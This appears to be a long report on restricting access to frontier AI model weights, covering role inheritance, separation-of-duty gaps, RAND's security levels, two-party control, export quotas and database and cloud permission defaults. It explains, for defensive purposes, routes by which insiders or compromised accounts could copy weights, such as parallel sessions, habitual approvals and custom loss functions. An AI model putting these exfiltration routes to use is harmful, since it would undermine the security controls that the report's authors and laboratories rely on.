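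A user can gain the permissions of two exclusive roles without holding a single role senior to both. In Li and colleagues' example, two senior roles each inherit from one of the exclusive roles, so a user who activates both senior roles can use the permissions of both junior roles. In the laboratory, this could be somebody assigned to both Research Lead and Security Manager.

The static rule has a similar gap if a system lets senior roles use junior permissions but does not count their members as authorised users of the junior roles, because the check then finds nobody in both sets. Joshi and colleagues' inheritance-only links do this, since a member of the senior role cannot activate the junior one. A laboratory that used them to stop its managers from activating Pretraining Engineer could accidentally disable its exclusion rules. It would need to find out whether the product checks the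 permissions people can use or only the roles they can activate.

Li and colleagues would close the dynamic gap by activating junior roles automatically along with their seniors, as in Kuhn's model, but this makes a role senior to both exclusive roles impossible to use. Sandhu's activation hierarchy avoids this. If the Chief Technology Officer role has activation-only links to Pretraining Engineer and Security Reviewer, it inherits neither role's permissions, but the officer can activate one or the other. Sandhu presents this as the solution to a problem Kuhn had noted, that an administrator has to assign such people to each exclusive role separately.

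Even a dynamic rule that works correctly is weak protection for model weights, because it applies to one session at a time. According to Sandhu's 1997 overview, a user may have several sessions open at once, each in a different window with different active roles. The Chief Technology Officer could activate Security Reviewer in one window to approve the copy and Pretraining Engineer in another to make it, and neither session would contain both roles. To prevent this, the laboratory would need the static rule, which requires leaving the officer's role unconnected to at least one of the two branches.

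## Taking checkpoint access out of the hierarchy

Blocking inheritance brought the number of people who can read a checkpoint at the invented laboratory back to 26. Each of them has standing access, meaning they can use the permission at any time without a new request. A Pretraining Engineer who spends a month writing documentation could copy a model on any day of that month.

The fourth position on seniority removes this standing access too. No rank or general role includes checkpoint-read. The laboratory keeps a short list of named people who may request it. A person on the list gets it for a stated task and a limited time, after a second person approves.

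RAND and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have both published versions of this idea. Neither presents it as an argument about role hierarchies, but their shared rule that nobody should have persistent access conflicts with such hierarchies. A Research Lead who inherits checkpoint-read has it for as long as she holds the role, so the rule excludes her access whatever her reasons for wanting it.

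### A request, step by step

Suppose a training run stops improving and a Pretraining Engineer wants to examine the latest checkpoint:

1. She signs in with a physical security key, names the checkpoint and states the task.
2. The system checks that she is on the list for that checkpoint.
3. A Security Reviewer reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. If the reviewer approves, the system gives her checkpoint-read on that file for four hours and records both names.
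5. After four hours the permission lapses, and nobody has to remember to remove it.

Let L(c) be the people who may ask to read checkpoint c, and A(c) the people who may approve. User u can read c at time t only if the system holds a grant, approved by v and running from s to e, such that:

u ∈ L(c), v ∈ A(c), v ≠ u, and s ≤ t < e

The rule does not refer to a role's place in a hierarchy, so adding a link between roles does not change who can open a file. But this works only if administrators also keep both lists out of the hierarchy. If the Pretraining Engineer and Storage Operator roles hold the permission to ask, senior roles inherit it through the general hierarchy, and 46 people may ask instead of 26. If managers also inherit permission to approve, two managers can approve each other's requests, because the condition v ≠ u only stops a manager from approving her own. Administrators could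 hold the lists in private roles, which have no seniors.

Rank can also affect approval without any inheritance. For example, a Research Lead might ask one of her own engineers, whose work she judges, to approve a request. The laboratory avoids this by using Security Reviewers, who do not report to the leads. However, the Chief Technology Officer directs all technical work, including security, so a reviewer would be deciding on a superior's request. The simplest solution is to leave the officer off the list.

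### RAND's limits on people and copies

RAND does not ask for any of this at its lower security levels. At the second level, which is meant to stop opportunistic professional attackers, the people with access include the whole relevant development team, so ordinary role assignments would be enough. RAND adds that this level does not cover insider threats, although they are among the biggest risks for a system with that much protection.

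The third level is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and its access rules are much stricter. Weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers cannot freely copy them. Permissions need periodic renewal. Only people with a concrete need get more flexible access, and RAND limits how many people can have it.

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people | What it allows |
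|---|---|---|
| Output-limited | 100 | Running any code on the weights, in a secure environment that restricts how much data comes out |
| Isolated network | 50 | Working freely with the weights on machines with no outside connections, in a room that storage devices may not enter or leave |
| Copying | 20 | Making another full copy, with approval each time from several people, including a key executive |

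The relevant limit for the laboratory is 20 people, because checkpoint-read there lets its holder take away a usable copy. Under the general hierarchy 46 people have this permission, and even the 26 who remain without inheritance are too many. The 46 would fit only within the second limit, which doesn't apply here. Because the limits are absolute numbers, they allow different shares of staff at different organisations. Twenty people are about 5 per cent of the laboratory's staff but would be less than 1 per cent of a company with 3,000 employees.

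Under the rule for copying, an executive such as the chief information security officer must approve each new copy but does not need read access to it.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless companies cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that safer interfaces make this choice easier, because people can work with the weights without being able to take them. At RAND's third security level, even authorised users do not get unrestricted read access to a copy of the weights, and anyone who needs that access must work on the isolated network.

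In one of RAND's examples, approved researchers can run any code they like but may each export only one gigabyte of results a month, and at most 50 accounts have this quota. RAND advises assuming that a model's effective size is a tenth of its actual size, so a one-terabyte model would count as 100 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need 100 months to export it, by which time it would be long out of date. Fifty colluding researchers, or one attacker who controlled all 50 accounts, would need two months. Keeping the list of approved researchers short therefore still matters when the interface is good, because the time a theft takes is inversely proportional to the number of accounts used.

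Adopting these interfaces would require changes to how researchers work as well as a shorter access list. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internal mechanisms, give full access to the weights and so meet none of its conditions. A laboratory would have to replace or adapt those tools, or move the work to the isolated network.

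At the fifth and highest level, nobody may interact with the system alone. RAND also proposes storing some copies in specialised hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights, so nobody of any rank could have checkpoint-read for those copies. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing implementation and considered the fifth level unachievable. It describes its benchmarks as a way to compare measures with likely results, rather than as a standard for companies to comply with.

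### Compartments

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels from weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Its main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it.

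The framework's second level includes role-based access control and the informal practice of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments, each with its own authorisation list and non-disclosure agreement. It also adds attribute-based access control, which considers facts such as a person's project or a file's classification, and just-in-time access, which is granted only when needed. The fourth level requires two people or a team to be involved in any access to the most sensitive insights. Although the framework concerns ideas rather than weights, the order suggests that its designers consider roles useful against opportunistic outsiders but insufficient once a company has to worry about its own staff.

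If a laboratory restricts who can learn about a new training technique, it should also restrict who can read the models trained with it, because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them. Suppose it divides its 20 Pretraining Engineers equally between two projects, and the 6 Storage Operators serve both. Each project's checkpoints then have 16 possible readers instead of 26. A Head of Research who inherited both groups' permissions would undo much of the benefit, since an attacker who took over her account could read both projects' checkpoints.

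Software can also undo the separation of checkpoint access from the hierarchy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with broad access to a company's code, might reveal compartmentalised information to unauthorised users. A list of named people would not cover an automated tool with standing access to checkpoint storage, and anyone who can instruct that tool might be able to use its access. The laboratory would therefore have to restrict its tools' accounts, and the people who control them, as carefully as it restricts staff access.

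Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the third level to impose noticeable constraints on daily work. But they say a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas. This partly answers the worry that restricting access makes a laboratory miss discoveries, because researchers could still discuss their methods fairly freely while very few could open the weight files.

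### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic has published a good deal about what it recommends and what it says it has done. These are two different kinds of evidence, and an outsider's test of the result is a third.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, like a vault that opens only with two people's keys. Nobody would have persistent access to the critical systems. An employee would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business justification. Anthropic maintained that even new AI labs without a large enterprise's resources could do this, and wrote that it was still implementing the control itself.

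A year later, the October edition of Anthropic's (2024) Responsible Scaling Policy set out what the company would have to show before treating a more dangerous model as adequately protected. The third safety level, ASL-3, required the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal weights. Anthropic expected its measures to include "weight access minimization", and it listed RAND's report on model weights among the guidance it would follow where appropriate. The policy committed Anthropic to this level of protection but did not limit the number of people with access.

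When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a working control in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under this control, no employee can reach the weights without signing in with a physical key, giving a reason and having a second person approve that particular request. Permission expires automatically, and the rule as described has no exemption for managers or executives. Two-party control supplements role-based access with least privilege, which remains among the company's other controls.

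It is harder to establish how closely practice matches this description. Anthropic reports that third parties audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. An audit of a design can show that a rule would work if everyone followed it. To find out whether people do, an auditor might sample past grants and check that each had a second approver. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic anticipated a test of this kind, a "sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness" of the controls. The 2025 report contains no results from such a test, and it doesn't give the number of employees who may ask for access, the share of requests that approvers refuse, or the length of a typical grant.

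In the same report, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. It does not say which controls had exceptions or who benefited from them. An exception to two-party control could restore the standing access that the control is meant to remove, so a company could start to reassure outsiders by publishing how many exceptions it has.

Other companies' statements can include even less information about who has access. In its reply to Reuters about its shared code repository, for example, OpenAI said where the weights are not kept but not who can open them.

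### Insiders in and out of scope

Two-party control applies to every employee who asks for access to the weights, but in 2025 Anthropic's security standard did not promise protection against all employees. Version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic quotes in its ASL-3 report, divided insiders by whether they could reach the systems that process model weights:

- A basic insider had neither persistent nor time-limited access to those systems.
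- A sophisticated insider had persistent access or could request time-limited access.

The ASL-3 standard covered basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or those working for a foreign state. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because it was defined by a person's access rather than their skill, so it included a careless engineer who could request access but not a highly skilled hacker in the marketing department.

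Under these definitions, the more people a company allows to ask for checkpoint-read, the fewer of its own staff it claims to be protected against. If the laboratory adopted the definitions and let 26 people ask, those 26 would be out of scope. If managers inherited the right to ask, the number would be 46. If every employee could ask, as a company might allow if it believed approval was a sufficient safeguard, all 434 would be out of scope and the standard would cover no insiders.

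The number could be higher than the list suggests, because the definition refers to systems that process weights rather than to the weights themselves. The laboratory's 30 Infrastructure Engineers, who maintain its computing systems, cannot read a checkpoint but may well have access to machines that load one. Counting them would raise the total from 26 to 56. People could reasonably disagree about whether they count, and the answer greatly affects what the standard guarantees.

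Although these people were out of scope, they still needed a second person's approval. In its announcement of the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic also said that it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. ASL-3 is different from RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees and does not exclude those who have access. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, so these definitions describe its position in 2025.

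### Delay

Restricting access slows researchers down, as advocates of inheritance point out, and researchers must wait each time they request a file. RAND accepts that security reviews of sensitive actions may cause significant delay. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity. It believed there were creative ways to limit the effect but didn't describe any.

The reviewers' workload depends heavily on how long each grant lasts. Suppose all 26 people on the laboratory's list need a checkpoint throughout every working day, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each request. If a grant lasts all day, the requests take 78 minutes, or about 5 minutes for each of the 15 Security Reviewers. If a grant lasts one hour, the 26 people make 208 requests over an eight-hour day, and each reviewer spends about 42 minutes on them.

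An urgent request at night could cost more. At the earlier estimate of about $36,000 for each idle hour of a training run, a 15-minute wait for an approver costs about $9,000. The wait is necessary only when somebody must read the file to make the repair. The laboratory would need a reviewer on call at all hours, but this should not be a great burden because RAND already expects round-the-clock security staff at its second security level.

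### Approval by habit

Short grants limit how long a person can misuse access, but they also increase the number of requests. A reviewer who sees 14 similar requests a day and has never found a bad one may stop reading them. Anthropic argues that two-party control makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights, but that holds only if the second person might refuse. If reviewers approve everything, an attacker who controls one engineer's account and security key gets the file, and the approval process only records the theft.

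I have seen no measurement of how often approvers catch a bad request, so it is hard to know how serious this problem is, but there are ways to reduce it. RAND recommends giving an outside team of testers employee credentials to simulate insider threats. The team could submit a plausible but false request and see whether a reviewer approves it. RAND also recommends that staff manually check a sample of what people do with their access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include compulsory holidays and job rotation at their fourth level, partly because irregularities tend to surface when the usual person is away. If reviewers took turns, a new one might question a request that the last one had approved every day for months.

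Even an attentive reviewer can approve only what the engineer says she intends to do. Once she has her four hours of access, the approval doesn't stop her from copying the file instead of examining it, so approval needs to be combined with limits on what can leave the system. In 2025, Anthropic described preliminary controls on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. It hoped eventually to make the rate so low that a thief would struggle to remove a model before being noticed.

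Requiring approval still makes theft harder than inherited access does, because a dishonest employee has to invent a reason, put it in writing under her own name and persuade someone else to accept it.

### Lists that grow

A short list may grow over time. Suppose the laboratory starts with 26 names and adds two a month for new projects without removing any. After ten months the list has 46 names, as many as had access under the general hierarchy, and after a year it has 50. Automatic time limits do not solve this problem, because they end each grant of access but leave people on the list with the right to request another.

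The obvious remedy is to make places on the list expire too. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and the laboratory could remove everyone without a current task at the same time. The record of requests would help identify them by showing who has not asked for a checkpoint in the past six months. Anyone removed by mistake would notice when they next needed a file and could apply to rejoin.

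A fixed limit such as RAND's 20 is stricter, because adding one person means removing another. Project managers would have to argue about whose need is greater, which is useful unless they get around the limit by sharing accounts or asking for exceptions. If a company keeps granting exceptions, its official list is no longer a reliable count of the people who can reach the weights.

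## Who needs to read a checkpoint

A laboratory that limits its access list to 20 names has to decide whose work requires opening a checkpoint. Defenders of inheritance assume that a lead sometimes needs to open the same checkpoints as her engineers, while Moffett and Lupu's argument implies that directing the work gives her no reason to. Who needs access depends on the task, and for most tasks even the engineers probably don't need to open a checkpoint themselves.

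A program usually reads the weights, and a person sees only the result. People need checkpoint-read if they have to work with the weights themselves, or if no tool gives them what they need without direct access. In the table, activations are the intermediate values that a model computes while processing an input.

| Task | What the person usually needs | When a person might need the file |
|---|---|---|
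| Resuming a training run | Permission to launch the job | The saved file is damaged |
| Fine-tuning | An interface that accepts training data and updates the model on the server | The interface does not support the method |
| Converting and compressing a model for deployment | Permission to run a reviewed program | The converted model gives wrong answers |
| Running evaluations | Inference access, sometimes with activations or fine-tuning | Rarely |
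| Interpretability research | An interface that reads and changes activations | The method analyses the weights themselves |
| Responding to an incident | Access logs and the power to suspend accounts | Identifying an altered copy |
| Approving a release | Evaluation reports and inference access | Never |
| Managing the people who do these tasks | Plans, run logs and results | Never |

### Training, fine-tuning and deployment

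Training software can load a checkpoint without anyone opening it, and some commercial services already work this way. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lets customers fine-tune open-weight models (models whose weights are public), including some with more than a trillion parameters, from an ordinary computer. The customer writes the training program, and the service does the heavy calculations on its own processors. The service can save and reload both the weights and the optimizer state, which the training algorithm needs to resume. Baseten documents a similar service.

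Both services also let customers download the trained weights, so a laboratory that built its own version would have to leave that function out. It would also have to control the training code, because an engineer who can change the code and launch jobs could add a line that copies the weights elsewhere. This would give her the equivalent of checkpoint-read permission. RAND's third security level requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code.

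For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two interfaces. The first takes a numerical input and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher works out how that output should change and sends the corrections, called gradients, to the second interface, which passes them back through the model. RAND would give these interfaces only to trusted researchers.

Tinker is more flexible, because customers can supply their own loss function. That is harmless when the model's weights are already public, but RAND warns that an engineer could use a custom loss function to extract the weights of a secret model. A laboratory could offer a fixed set of reviewed loss functions and run any others on a server that limits how much data comes out.

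Converting a model for deployment comes closer to requiring access to the file. The conversion program reads every weight and writes a new full copy, often a compressed one that is easier to steal. RAND's rule that several people must approve each full copy suits this task well. The Storage Operator who starts the program still doesn't need to open either copy. He can run reviewed code that writes to controlled storage, then check the result by comparing both versions' answers to the same questions. If the answers differ, one or two people may need temporary access to compare the files.

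### Evaluations

Outside evaluators can do a lot of testing without the weights. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, companies often restrict them to black-box access, which means they can query the model but not see its internals. They can still look for dangerous capabilities and for ways around the safeguards. If the company gives them a version that does not refuse requests, they can also estimate what the model could do without its safety training.

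These restrictions make the results less reliable, though. The same paper argues that testers find weaknesses more effectively when they can see activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as very limited and predicts that such access will matter more as evaluators reach the limits of black-box testing.

A laboratory could reasonably conclude that its 40 Evaluation Researchers need more than ordinary inference access. But an interface can return activations or accept fine-tuning data while the weights stay on the server, and *Expanding External Access* recommends such an interface for outside evaluators. The evaluation team in the earlier example, which needed to examine checkpoints for a week, might have managed with one.

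The laboratory has to restrict these interfaces too, although it can at least close a tester's account. A tester might work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, or plan a cyberattack using a version that does not refuse requests.

### Interpretability research

Researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms have the strongest case for reading a checkpoint, because they often ask questions that no existing tool can answer. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report, said that laboratories do, in some sense, need hundreds of people to have access to the weights, and named model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers. He did not name managers, although he was giving examples rather than a complete list. He proposed making the access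 safer, but acknowledged that many employees would complain if they could only use predefined code.

Researchers have worked through remote tools for years. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Anthropic that ran a model on a server and let researchers read or change its activations from their own notebooks. Anthropic's staff used it for essentially all their interpretability work. But Garcon also returned the weights on request and ran any code that researchers sent, so it did not protect the model from them. Its use shows that researchers find a remote server convenient, but not that they can work without the checkpoint file.

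*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a shared service that runs researchers' experiments on very large open-weight models. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes this as access "without requiring user custody of model parameters". Experiments are also faster to set up because researchers don't have to load the weights.

### How far interfaces have caught up

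An advocate of broader access would say that interfaces lag behind research, so a laboratory that relies on them will delay its best people. Several publications from 2026 support this. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* reports that earlier systems could not both record activations and change them in several layers at normal speed when a model was spread over many processors. *vLLM Hook v1* describes a similar limitation in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, and offers an extension to fix it. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that its engineers had to modify the software that ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, to get the model's activations.

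Since then, the gap has narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute released *vLLM-Lens*, which can read and change activations in models of that size. In one test, it ran three lie detectors on 371 samples from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports recording activations while slowing batch processing by only 0.4 to 6.8 per cent. In August, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) announced an open-source engine that also supports circuit tracing, a method for following a computation through a model.

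The improvement is uneven. *vLLM-Lens* covers only the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between a model's layers, and its developers say that measuring anywhere else requires editing the source code. Yu and colleagues' tool cannot record attention scores, which show how much the model draws on each earlier word, unless someone modifies the optimised code that computes them. Fine-tuning services have also improved unevenly. In October 2025, Thinking Machines listed image input and full fine-tuning as future features. By May 2026 it had added image input but still offered only low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights instead of changing all the original ones. Thinking Machines, which sells the service, says this works as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses.

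A researcher who needs a feature the interface lacks has to wait for someone to add it, or write the code herself and have it reviewed. This can be frustrating, and it is a reason to employ more engineers on the interface. It justifies giving her the checkpoint only if the work is urgent or the feature would be very hard to build.

A more serious limitation is that the developers of these tools worked mainly with open-weight models and were not trying to keep the weights secret. Their results show that researchers can do a lot through an interface, but not that the interface would stop a thief. A laboratory would still have to limit the output. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits could prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

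Goodfire's project shows why researchers might object to export quotas. The company recorded activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Exporting them under RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month would take about 2,750 years. A quota high enough for this work would not protect the weights, because a trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per weight takes up only half a terabyte.

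The researcher would therefore have to analyse the activations inside the secure environment and export only the findings. Garcon's users already did some of this for speed. They could, for example, send code that ran millions of texts through a model and kept only the ten strongest activations for each neuron. Nevo likewise suggested that the server send only a chart's data points and the researcher's computer draw the chart.

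Some work may still require free access to the weights. Nevo said that people disagree about whether certain kinds of interpretability research need it, and proposed that researchers who need such access work on an isolated network like the one RAND describes. The laboratory would then grant access for a particular project, regardless of the researcher's seniority.

### What is left for a lead or manager

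Incident response gives managers little reason to read a checkpoint. Even for its lowest security level, RAND expects a security team to audit the logs after a breach and try to identify and close the flaw. The logs have to record which account accessed the weights and when. If investigators find a suspicious file, a program can compare its digital fingerprint with those of the laboratory's checkpoints. Compression would change the fingerprint, so someone might have to compare the weights to identify a compressed copy, but an engineer on the access list could do this.

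Approving a release and supervising a team both mean judging the model by its test results and by using it. A Head of Research who doubts a result needs an evaluator to repeat the test, perhaps with deeper access to the model than before.

Leads therefore don't need checkpoint-read access just because they are leads. The three who still write code may need it for that work.

If most of the 20 Pretraining Engineers only launch jobs and read the results, those engineers don't need checkpoint-read either. A laboratory that denies its leads access because they don't need it, but gives it to every engineer without checking whether they do, is still assigning access by job title.

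### Logged use as a test of need

Access logs can help to settle these disputes. A senior role's holder probably has a real need if the records show the following:

- She has repeatedly opened checkpoints for a task that she named.
- The task used the contents of the file, so a list of file names and dates would not have been enough.
- No available interface could have done the job.
- Nobody who already had access could have done it in time.

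An access log only partly shows who needs to read a checkpoint, because it records accounts and times but not reasons. The laboratory would have to match the log with the requests in which people explain what they want to do.

Suppose that, according to the log, 5 of the 15 people in senior roles (Research Leads, Heads of Research and the Chief Technology Officer) opened a checkpoint in the past six months. Three are the leads who write code. A fourth lead opened files only to see when engineers had saved them. The fifth is a Head of Research whose account runs a weekly script left over from an old project. Only the three coding leads have shown any need to read checkpoints, and an interface might replace some of their use as well.

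Logged use can overstate or understate a person's need for access. People may open files out of habit or to stay on the access list, and a thief's copying would also count as use. Someone who has opened nothing in six months may still be needed in a rare emergency.

The laboratory could get better evidence by withdrawing checkpoint-read from everyone in a senior role for three months. It would keep a fast procedure for requesting the permission, and record each request and whether an interface would have been enough. It could also run an emergency drill in that period. If the leads made few requests and the drill went well, their access was unnecessary. If they made many requests that no interface could meet, the laboratory should assign the permission directly to those who asked, and its engineers could use the requests to decide which features to build next.

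## How much access inheritance adds in practice

In the invented laboratory, 20 of the 46 people who can read a checkpoint have that permission only through inheritance. The share depends on the organisation chart, so a real company's could be much higher or lower, and few companies have published enough to check. Schaad, Moffett and Jacob observe in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (2001) that firms with working role systems often refuse to describe them for security reasons, so researchers have to test their ideas on toy examples.

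### A bank that did without inheritance

Dresdner Bank had 50,659 employees. Since 1990 it had run a central system that supplied more than 60 applications, from credit checks to Unix accounts, with each user's access rights. Each role combined an official position with a job function, such as "financial analyst/Group Manager". The 65 positions and 368 functions allowed 23,920 roles, but the bank used only about 1,300, for about 40,000 users.

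Although the positions were strictly ranked, no role inherited anything from another. Administrators assigned each role its own access rights in each application. This did not stop managers from having their subordinates' access, as two of the bank's roles show:

| Application | Rights of a financial analyst who is a Clerk | Rights of a financial analyst who is a Group Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Money market instruments | 4 | 5 |
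| Derivatives trading | 6 | 7 |
| Interest instruments | 6 | 6 |
| Private customer instruments | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 22 |

The manager's 22 rights include all 16 of the clerk's, so inheritance would have given the manager no additional access. It would only have saved administrators work, because they could have recorded 22 rights instead of 38.

A company can therefore reject inheritance and still give its managers everything their staff have, one deliberate assignment at a time.

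Schaad and colleagues do not know whether the same pattern held further up, but they suspect that a Head of Division who inherited from the roles below might get more rights than the job required. They consider a rule under which a role inherits only from lower positions with the same function, so a manager of financial analysts would inherit nothing from the share technicians. Suppose the laboratory used this rule, and 4 of its 12 Research Leads had pretraining as their function and 2 of its 5 Infrastructure Managers had storage. The heads of research and the Chief Technology Officer would inherit nothing, because their functions match nobody else's. In total, 32 people would have checkpoint-read rather than 46.

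Even this narrower inheritance worried them, because it might break the bank's rules on separation of duties. In their software company example, a project manager who inherits permission to read the code repository might ship bad code before the senior programmer has released it. They write that the bank would have to re-examine its table of rights in detail before introducing inheritance, and they expect that this would severely restrict how much inheritance it could use.

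The bank did have excess access, but from another source. A user could hold up to four roles, for example to cover for a sick colleague, and the system had no sessions, so anyone who signed in had the rights of all their roles at once. In a system like this, a lead who holds Pretraining Engineer as a second role has checkpoint-read permission all day, whatever she is working on. The bank also gave consultants direct access to applications, without roles, so the checks on permanent staff did not cover them.

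Job changes caused fewer problems. The system copied positions and functions from the personnel database every night, so people's old access ended when the personnel department recorded that they had left or moved. A nightly copy at the laboratory would make a promoted engineer less likely to keep his old role.

The evidence from the bank is old and covers one organisation. Schaad and colleagues did not examine which rights people used, and they lacked the data to break down roles by position. Their findings show that a large, strictly ranked organisation could manage access through roles for a decade without inheritance, but not how much of its managers' access was unnecessary.

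### Unused permissions in cloud software

Researchers have since measured unused permissions, though in software rather than among staff. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 real serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Its analysis tool, PrivLess, compared the permissions developers had given each application with those it needed, and found excess permissions in 47.7 per cent of the applications. In the most extreme case, the tool could have removed 99.65 per cent of the privileges.

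About 148 of the applications, 18.8 per cent, had unnecessary permissions that could be used for privilege escalation, meaning that the program, or somebody who took control of it, could obtain further permissions. Such a program at the laboratory might lack checkpoint-read but be able to acquire it. The count of 46 people would then be too low, because it leaves out everyone who controls such a program.

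These figures are weak evidence about inheritance. Developers wrote the policies for individual applications, so the excess probably came from permissions that were too broad to begin with. Applications also have no rank and are not promoted. The study does show that excess permissions are common even where no senior role accumulates them, so a laboratory that removes every inheritance link should still expect to find some.

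No published study appears to have measured how much of managers' access comes from inheritance alone. The calculation would be simple for a company with the right records. For a permission p, let D(p) be the people who have it through a role assigned to them directly, and A(p) everyone who has it by any route. The share that inheritance adds is:

inherited share of p = (|A(p)| − |D(p)|) / |A(p)|

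Inheritance accounts for (46 − 26) / 46, or about 43 per cent, of the people who hold checkpoint-read in the laboratory. A high share is harmful only if the 20 extra people do not need the permission. An average over all permissions would be misleading, because hundreds of routine ones would hide the few that matter.

### What a senior role gets in five products

A laboratory rarely writes its own access control system, so its managers' access depends partly on the defaults of the products it uses, and these defaults vary widely. The products include Snowflake, a commercial service for storing and analysing data; PostgreSQL, an open-source database; Kubernetes, which runs programs, including training jobs, across many machines; and Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rent out computing and storage.

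| Product | What passes access upward | What the senior side gets by default |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | An administrator grants the junior role to the senior one | Nothing before the grant, and all the junior role's privileges after it |
| PostgreSQL | An administrator makes the senior role a member of the junior one | All the junior role's privileges, as soon as the user connects |
| Kubernetes | A label on one role copies its rules into a combined role | Nothing from an unlabelled role |
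| Google Cloud | A grant high in the tree of resources covers everything beneath it | Nothing from other roles, but access to every resource below the grant |
| AWS | No inheritance between roles | Nothing, unless a policy lets the user switch to another role |

Snowflake lets customers decide whether roles inherit access, but advises them to use inheritance. In its *Configuring access control*, the last step in creating a role is to grant it to another role, which is optional but "highly recommended". The blogger zatoima, summarising the documentation, explains that a new custom role starts out unconnected, so by default even the account administrator cannot change or delete the objects it creates. The preferred remedy is to place custom roles beneath SYSADMIN, the built-in system administrator role.

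The advice makes sense for maintenance, since somebody has to be able to delete a table whose owner has left. But the grant passes every privilege up the hierarchy, including permission to read the data. Suppose the laboratory kept a compressed model in Snowflake and created a custom role that let its 26 direct readers open it. If it followed the advice and four Infrastructure Engineers outside that group held SYSADMIN, 30 people could read the model. The senior staff in this hierarchy are the people who look after the database, and they need not be managers. The Chief Technology Officer gets no access unless someone assigns that person a role.

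Snowflake's *Access control considerations* calls the account administrator the most powerful role, but not a superuser. The role can manage an object only if it, or a role beneath it, has sufficient privileges. Leaving a sensitive role out of the hierarchy therefore has a limited effect, because account administrators can also change who holds which role. An administrator who wanted the model could grant herself the role that reads it. The system can record that grant, which she would not need if she had inherited the access.

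Snowflake's *Overview of Access Control* recommends separating privileges for managing the account from privileges on particular data. An administrator who needs both should put the data privileges in a custom role and assign that role to the built-in one. This makes the list of assignments easier to read, but the built-in role still inherits the data privileges.

PostgreSQL has two options that closely match the user and permission inheritance that Li and colleagues distinguish. As PostgreSQL's manual explains, a role that joins another with the INHERIT option can use its privileges automatically. With the SET option, it can temporarily become the other role, and the session then has that role's privileges instead of its own. Suppose the laboratory's database has a role for each job and makes Research Lead a member of Pretraining Engineer:

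| INHERIT | SET | What a lead can do with the engineers' privileges |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Use them at once, or switch to the engineers' role |
| Off | On | Use them only after switching |
| On | Off | Use them at once, but not switch |
| Off | Off | Neither |

Both options are on by default, which grants the most access. According to PostgreSQL's *doc*, a change to its documentation, administrators before version 16 could set inheritance only for the senior role as a whole, not for each membership. An older database therefore could not let leads inherit Evaluation Researcher's access while requiring them to switch roles to use Pretraining Engineer's.

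Turning inheritance off at one link also affects the roles above it. In the manual's example, joe inherits from admin, which is a member of wheel but does not inherit from it. When joe connects, he has admin's privileges but not wheel's, because inheritance stops at the first link where it is off. At the laboratory, turning off INHERIT between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer would also stop the heads of research from inheriting the engineers' privileges. The heads could still use those privileges by switching to the Pretraining Engineer role, unless the administrator also turned off SET.

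Kubernetes doesn't rank roles, but it has aggregated roles, which a background program fills with the rules of every role that has a particular label. The built-in admin, edit and view roles work this way, and administrators often add labels so that these roles cover new kinds of object. A label that adds rules to edit also adds them to admin, because admin includes everything in edit. Whoever adds the label may not check who holds the admin role.

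Even before anyone adds a label, the built-in admin role can read Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, within its own section of the cluster. If the laboratory stores the key to an encrypted checkpoint in one of these Secrets, a team's administrator who can also copy the encrypted file has checkpoint-read, even though no role's permissions include checkpoints by name.

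In Google Cloud, how much access a role gives depends on where in the resource tree an administrator grants it. The organisation is at the top, followed by folders, projects, and individual resources such as storage buckets. A role granted at one level applies to everything beneath it. The access policy on a lower resource can add access but can't remove inherited access; blocking that requires a separate deny policy.

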